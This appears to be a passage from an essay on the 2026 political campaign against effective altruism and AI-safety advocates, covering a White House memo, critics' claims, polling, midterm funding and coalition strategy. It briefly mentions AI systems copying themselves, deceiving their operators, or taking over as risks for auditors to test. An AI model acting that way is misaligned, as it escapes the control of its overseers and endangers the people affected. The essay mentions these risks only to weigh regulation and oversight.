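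A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claims that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, although Amodei says he is not a member of the movement.

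Only the phrase about hypothetical people concerns longtermism. It is a hostile but recognisable summary of strong longtermism, since Greaves and MacAskill hold that the far future matters most in the most important choices. It has very little to do with Coxon's warning, because almost everyone who would die in a catastrophe before 2030 is alive now.

Much of the press coverage was about the campaigners personally. Mother Jones describes a New York Post story that called effective altruists "woke elitists", and another about the romantic life of Nate Soares that barely discussed his work. Michael later told Fox News that people with "death-cult-like philosophies" were part of a coordinated campaign to frighten the public for the benefit of established companies. In November the Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, extended the charge to universities. Its *Investigation* accuses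 effective altruist organisations of paying recent graduates to recruit undergraduates, and says outright that ethical theory is not the issue.

### Checking DataRepublican's claims

DataRepublican says more about the philosophy than the memo does, claiming, for instance, that effective altruists never have to explain how AI would kill everyone because "a non-zero chance multiplied by an extinction-level event" is all they need to justify acting.

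Some longtermist arguments do come close to this, most obviously Bostrom's example of a project that cuts the risk of extinction by one hundred-millionth. But his calculation still requires the project to lower the risk, and a risk can be well above zero without anyone knowing how to lower it. Greaves and MacAskill also accept that, on their restricted estimate, malaria nets would do more good than AI safety if the risk and the effect of the spending were both small enough. A non-zero chance also can't explain why longtermists worry more about AI than about asteroids, since the chance of a deadly asteroid isn't zero.

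The claim is even less accurate as a description of campaigners. Elmore puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 per cent, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to certain. They may be badly wrong, but their mistake would be about the facts.

DataRepublican also writes that an unnamed effective altruist counted 10¹⁴ potential lives lost for every year in which humanity fails to secure its future. The likeliest source is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. His estimate for biological humans comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ lives, but for each second of delay, which is about 10²¹ a year. So if this is the source, DataRepublican has understated the figure about ten million times. (Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is exactly 10¹⁴, but that is their total for the whole future.)

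The more serious error is about what Bostrom used the number to show. He was counting what humanity loses by settling space later, so on its own the figure is a reason to develop technology faster. His argument for putting safety first uses the total size of the future instead.

DataRepublican's better objection is that nobody can calculate the value of the future "in any meaningful respect". Cremer and Kemp, who want more democratic control of these risks, say something similar. But the objection is hard to use only against people who want to slow down, because someone who thinks the distant effects of technology are unknowable can't be confident that racing ahead of China will turn out well.

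One of DataRepublican's own examples supports restraint. Suppose that risky research on a virus has a 70 per cent chance of preventing the next swine flu and a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak that kills ten million people. DataRepublican expects many conservatives to reject the research. The risk of a leak amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, while a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive amounts to 80 million. Neither figure counts unborn people. A conservative who would ban the virus research can still oppose a pause on AI, but needs to argue that the risk is much lower than 1 per cent, that a pause would not reduce it, or that the benefits of AI are far greater.

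### The charge from the left and centre

In October a writer for The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, argued that effective altruism gives the very rich a moral excuse for getting richer. If the best act is the one with the highest return, a billionaire can describe almost any gain in wealth as a step towards a better future. The writer cites Sam Bankman-Fried, who admitted after his exchange collapsed that much of his talk about ethics had been for show.

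The article also attacks the movement's habit of comparing good causes with each other. A programme that helps former prisoners find work might cost $10,000 a week, which the writer calculates could save as many as eight lives if spent on malaria nets. (At GiveWell's current figure of $5,500 a life, it would save about two.) A strict effective altruist might conclude that the programme does harm by using up the money. DataRepublican makes a similar complaint about shrimp, citing Rethink Priorities estimates that give 32 shrimp the same moral weight as one person, but concedes that the researchers don't present these as measures of absolute worth.

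Josh Marshall, who founded the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, is less sure what to conclude. He considers the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of absurd ideas, and it worries him that so many people who fear AI hold them. He notes that Coxon spent formative years among London's rationalists, but he says the absurdity of the ideas doesn't show that AI is fine. In October Marshall added that the same kinds of people are everywhere among those building AI and those raising the alarm. He finds it bizarre that the industry calls AI inevitable and also says it may well exterminate everyone.

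All three distrust a small, well-funded group with unusual beliefs and great influence over a technology that affects everyone. That complaint doesn't depend on population ethics. They disagree about what to do. DataRepublican wants to deny effective altruists power, and the administration wants American companies to build AI faster. The objection in *The New Republic* applies equally to rich men who oppose regulation, and its author says effective altruists and the "techno-fascist right" overlap.

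Another critic, Greenwood (2026), would have other people regulate AI. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* compares AI with drones, which aviation engineers and safety officials made safer through years of dull work on collisions and falling debris. Greenwood imagines a government that instead pays eccentric bloggers to worry about clever dogs growing thumbs and flying the drones. The comparison holds only if the danger from AI is equally far-fetched. But even someone who takes that danger seriously could want experienced regulators in charge, with legal powers and no stake in AI companies.

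### Singer's reply

Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders of effective altruism, and the White House memo describes him as the movement's philosophical authority. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a newspaper column published in Spanish, Singer says that this exaggerates his importance and that the memo brings up his most controversial remarks on other subjects without showing that they influenced anyone in the movement.

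At first he took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. Most of his reply is about how effective altruists spend their money. GiveWell says donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and estimates that this will save over 340,000 lives. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61 per cent would have put the movement's resources into reducing present suffering among people and animals, while 35 per cent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

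This is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists prefer hypothetical people to living ones. But Singer concedes that concern about AI has grown a great deal inside and outside the movement since the survey. A survey of members is also weak evidence about influence in Washington, which depends more on a few large donors.

Singer's other point is harder for the administration to answer. He says he has never been an "AI doomer" and has often objected to the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. He still wants governments to control AI, because the risk of extremely serious harm, even harm that humanity would survive, is no longer a long-term matter. He fears that Trump is turning AI safety into a partisan cause, as he did with climate change, and that this would make international cooperation impossible.

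### Whether the charge persuades anyone

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 vote.

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 20% | 17% | 26% |
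| There is a moderate risk that it will | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

The first three answers add up to the 63 per cent that made headlines, but "moderate" is vague, and someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent might choose it. The question about a pause also combined two ideas. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish news report, people who chose a pause were agreeing both that AI is already good enough and that stopping would reduce the risks. About half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believe their warnings, while 26 per cent called the warnings marketing.

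Forlini cites this poll in suggesting that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign. The poll can't show that, because the interviews ended just as the campaign was starting, but it does provide a baseline. Before most people had heard the slogan, about six in ten Trump voters and seven in ten Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the gap between them on a pause was only slightly wider.

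Later polls show no collapse in concern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73 per cent of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that a poll published in October also found that eight in ten want AI kept under human control and few trust either party to manage it. Singer cites a March survey in which 66 per cent wanted to slow AI down. These pollsters asked different questions, so small differences between their results mean nothing, but a very successful campaign would probably have had a visible effect on them.

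People can answer all these questions without having heard of effective altruism. A pollster could measure the effect of the charge itself by showing half of a sample a warning about AI and the other half the same warning with the memo's description of the people behind it. The pollster could then compare the two halves' support for a pause among Republicans and among Democrats. The charge could fail with the public as a whole and still work on Republican legislators, whose votes a federal law would need.

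Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping them in important races. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main political funds. Public First, which is unrelated to the pollster of the same name and counts Amodei among its funders, spent more than $63 million on candidates who want stricter rules. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen backs, spent at least $54 million in favour of light regulation. Its candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided, but many of them had safe seats, so the higher success rate is weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

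Michael was therefore right that people who want AI regulation now spend heavily on politics. Their opponents spend nearly as much, and Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election.

The result is weak evidence that voters were worried about extinction. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cites a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more of them named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement. Voters sided against data centres in 44 of the 45 local ballot questions with complete counts, but their main complaints were about noise, electricity bills and the environment. Blocking data centres in some states would not stop AI development, since companies can build elsewhere and engineers can get more out of the chips they have.

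### How people judge extinction

To choose their words well, campaigners need to know why people think extinction would be bad. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) by giving members of the public a version of Parfit's comparison between three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and extinction. Only about a quarter of participants thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second.

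The answers changed with the scenario. Nearly half of people thought extinction was uniquely bad if the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone. About half did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did if humanity would otherwise go on to a future much better than the present. So most people think first of the deaths, but many can also care about the future if they have reason to think it would be good. The size of the population doesn't seem to be what persuades them.

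Trippenbach and colleagues' results also favour a plain appeal to jobs and children. In the older tests that MacAskill cited, appeals to the long-term future did no worse than appeals to existential risk, but the audience was educated and the tests took place before anyone in the White House had reason to quote such appeals.

### Four ways to answer

Campaigners could argue only from the interests of people alive now. This fits what they already publish, and refuting the total view would not refute their argument. But they would then have to count all of a pause's effects on living people, including the deaths of patients while cures are delayed, and they would find it harder to defend a pause that brings only small gains in safety. The attacks would also continue. Coxon wrote about living people, and journalists still looked into his friends. A better argument about extinction doesn't answer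 an accusation about money and recruitment, such as the one in *The Harvard Salient*.

Campaigners can take a middle course by talking about children and grandchildren. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, so a parent has an ordinary reason to care about risks over the whole century. Politicians already talk this way. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who took money from the fund that opposes strict regulation, said that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids".

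This appeal concerns only two or three generations, which is enough to justify considerable caution but not to put tiny reductions in risk ahead of everything else. It also covers very different dangers. A voter who hears that AI threatens children may think first of chatbots and bullying, and be satisfied with a law on those. Concern for family can also weigh against caution, since grandparents may be waiting for a treatment that AI could help develop.

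The most candid answer is to defend longtermism. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, has chosen to be open about the movement as a whole. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he says that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", that people are now curious to learn more, and that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI has. A campaigner who explains longtermism in public leaves opponents nothing to expose, and may recruit donors and researchers who care about the distant future.

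The campaign then has to win an argument it doesn't need. Voters who would support a testing law because they fear for their own lives would first hear about trillions of unborn people, and perhaps about digital minds and shrimp. Schubert, Caviola and Faber's results suggest that campaigners who take this course should talk about how good the future could be and leave out the multiplication. Individuals who are asked directly should say what they believe, but a coalition whose members disagree about population ethics has no reason to adopt one view as its own.

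Campaigners could also refuse money from effective altruists. That would be the clearest answer to the accusation that rich donors have manufactured the alarm, and PauseAI US already manages mostly without the largest funder. But its projected budget of $440,000 is less than a hundredth of what Public First spent on the midterms. Researchers would suffer too, since Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, whose staff helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

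It is also hard to decide whose money such a rule should cover. Amodei says he isn't an effective altruist, so a campaign could accept his donation even though he runs one of the companies the law would regulate. The writer in *The New Republic* would presumably object to any billionaire. A rule against money from anyone with a large stake in an AI company would address the more serious conflict of interest. Campaigns could also limit the share of their budget that any one donor provides, and publish both rules. These rules would slow their growth, when many of them think there are only a few years left.

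It seems sensible for most groups to focus on AI's risks to living people and their children, and to disclose fully who funds them. Donors and philosophers can keep debating longtermism in public under their own names.

### Working with the critics

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors asked for transparency and for builders to be accountable for what their products do. Pinker wants independent oversight, and Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies. They could all support a law that requires developers to disclose how they build and test their systems, pay for damage the systems cause, and accept auditors they can't choose or dismiss.

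Critics of present harms would want auditors to check training data, discrimination and working conditions, while people who fear an AI takeover would want them to test whether a system can copy itself or deceive its operators. A law can require both if it funds both kinds of expert. Liability would help most with ordinary harms and with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can sue after human extinction, so campaigners who fear it would still need a legal power to stop a release beforehand.

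Stephen Casper, who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, is a useful ally for both sides. He told Shapira that he supports a pause, although he worries relatively little about a rogue AI killing everyone. He is more afraid that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public becomes dependent and weak, and he wants taxes and regulation to keep the companies in check. He still puts the chance of doom at 5 to 10 per cent, so he isn't a sceptic in LeCun's sense. He considers that chance high enough to dominate the choice of what to work on, as long as people can do something about the risk.

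Casper also wants to halt research on making superintelligent systems obey their creators, because he doesn't trust the creators. Many people who fear extinction regard that research as humanity's best hope. They and Casper could vote for the same pause and then disagree about what to do during it. Casper also has a past that DataRepublican would recognise: he entered the field after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018, and now jokes that he is adjacent to effective altruism three times over.

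The alliances in Washington are stranger. On 15 September, the week of the Pentagon's slogan, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined a forum called the Pro-Human Assembly. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders's complaint that "a handful of the richest people in the world" make nearly all the decisions about AI. It is difficult to portray Bannon as an effective altruist, and a critic of longtermism could fully agree with Sanders's complaint.

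Such alliances can break down over which candidates to support. The Center for AI Safety says that the newly elected officials who favour strong measures such as a pause are mostly progressives. Yet Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping the North Carolina congresswoman Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger in her primary. Foushee wants transparency and technical standards for AI, so the choice was reasonable for a group that wants regulation. But some of the money came from the head of an AI company, and it helped defeat a candidate from the wing most likely to vote for a pause.

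### Where the premise still matters

People can join a coalition without agreeing on population ethics, but some later decisions will divide them. Most obviously, they will disagree about when a pause should end, since a longtermist would prolong one for much smaller gains in safety than others would. A coalition can settle this in advance by writing the acceptable level of risk into its proposal and naming the body that decides whether developers have met it. If the members can't agree on a level, they are better off finding out before the law passes.

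Bargaining is the next difficulty. A spokesman for Leading the Future points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its supporters will have to give something up. Suppose that opponents offer compulsory audits of the most capable models in return for cancelling state laws on chatbots and hiring software. Suppose also that the audits would cut the risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and that the state laws would prevent 20,000 early deaths. If only living people count, the audits save

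8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected lives,

and the deal is a bad one. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake they save ten billion, and a longtermist should accept at once.

Critics who focus on present harms therefore have a good reason to be wary of longtermist allies, even honest ones. Campaigners could reassure them by publicly promising to oppose any federal law that removes existing state protections. The critics might believe this promise because a longtermist would have to give up something valuable to keep it.

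The premise also affects the case for working inside AI companies. The Center for AI Safety describes a current debate over whether to persuade developers to stop or help the most responsible ones stay ahead. Suppose a researcher expects that joining a company will cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If only living people count, this would save 80 lives in expectation, and the researcher could save as many by donating about $440,000 over a career to buy malaria nets. If Bostrom's future lives count, it would save 100 million in expectation, far more than any donation the researcher could afford.

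But if the same work raises the risk by one hundred-millionth by helping the company build dangerous systems sooner, the loss is just as large. Elmore thinks this is what usually happens, while the people who left effective altruist organisations for Anthropic presumably think the reverse. A longtermist has more reason than anyone to find out who is right before taking the job, for instance by asking what the company's safety staff have managed to delay or prevent.
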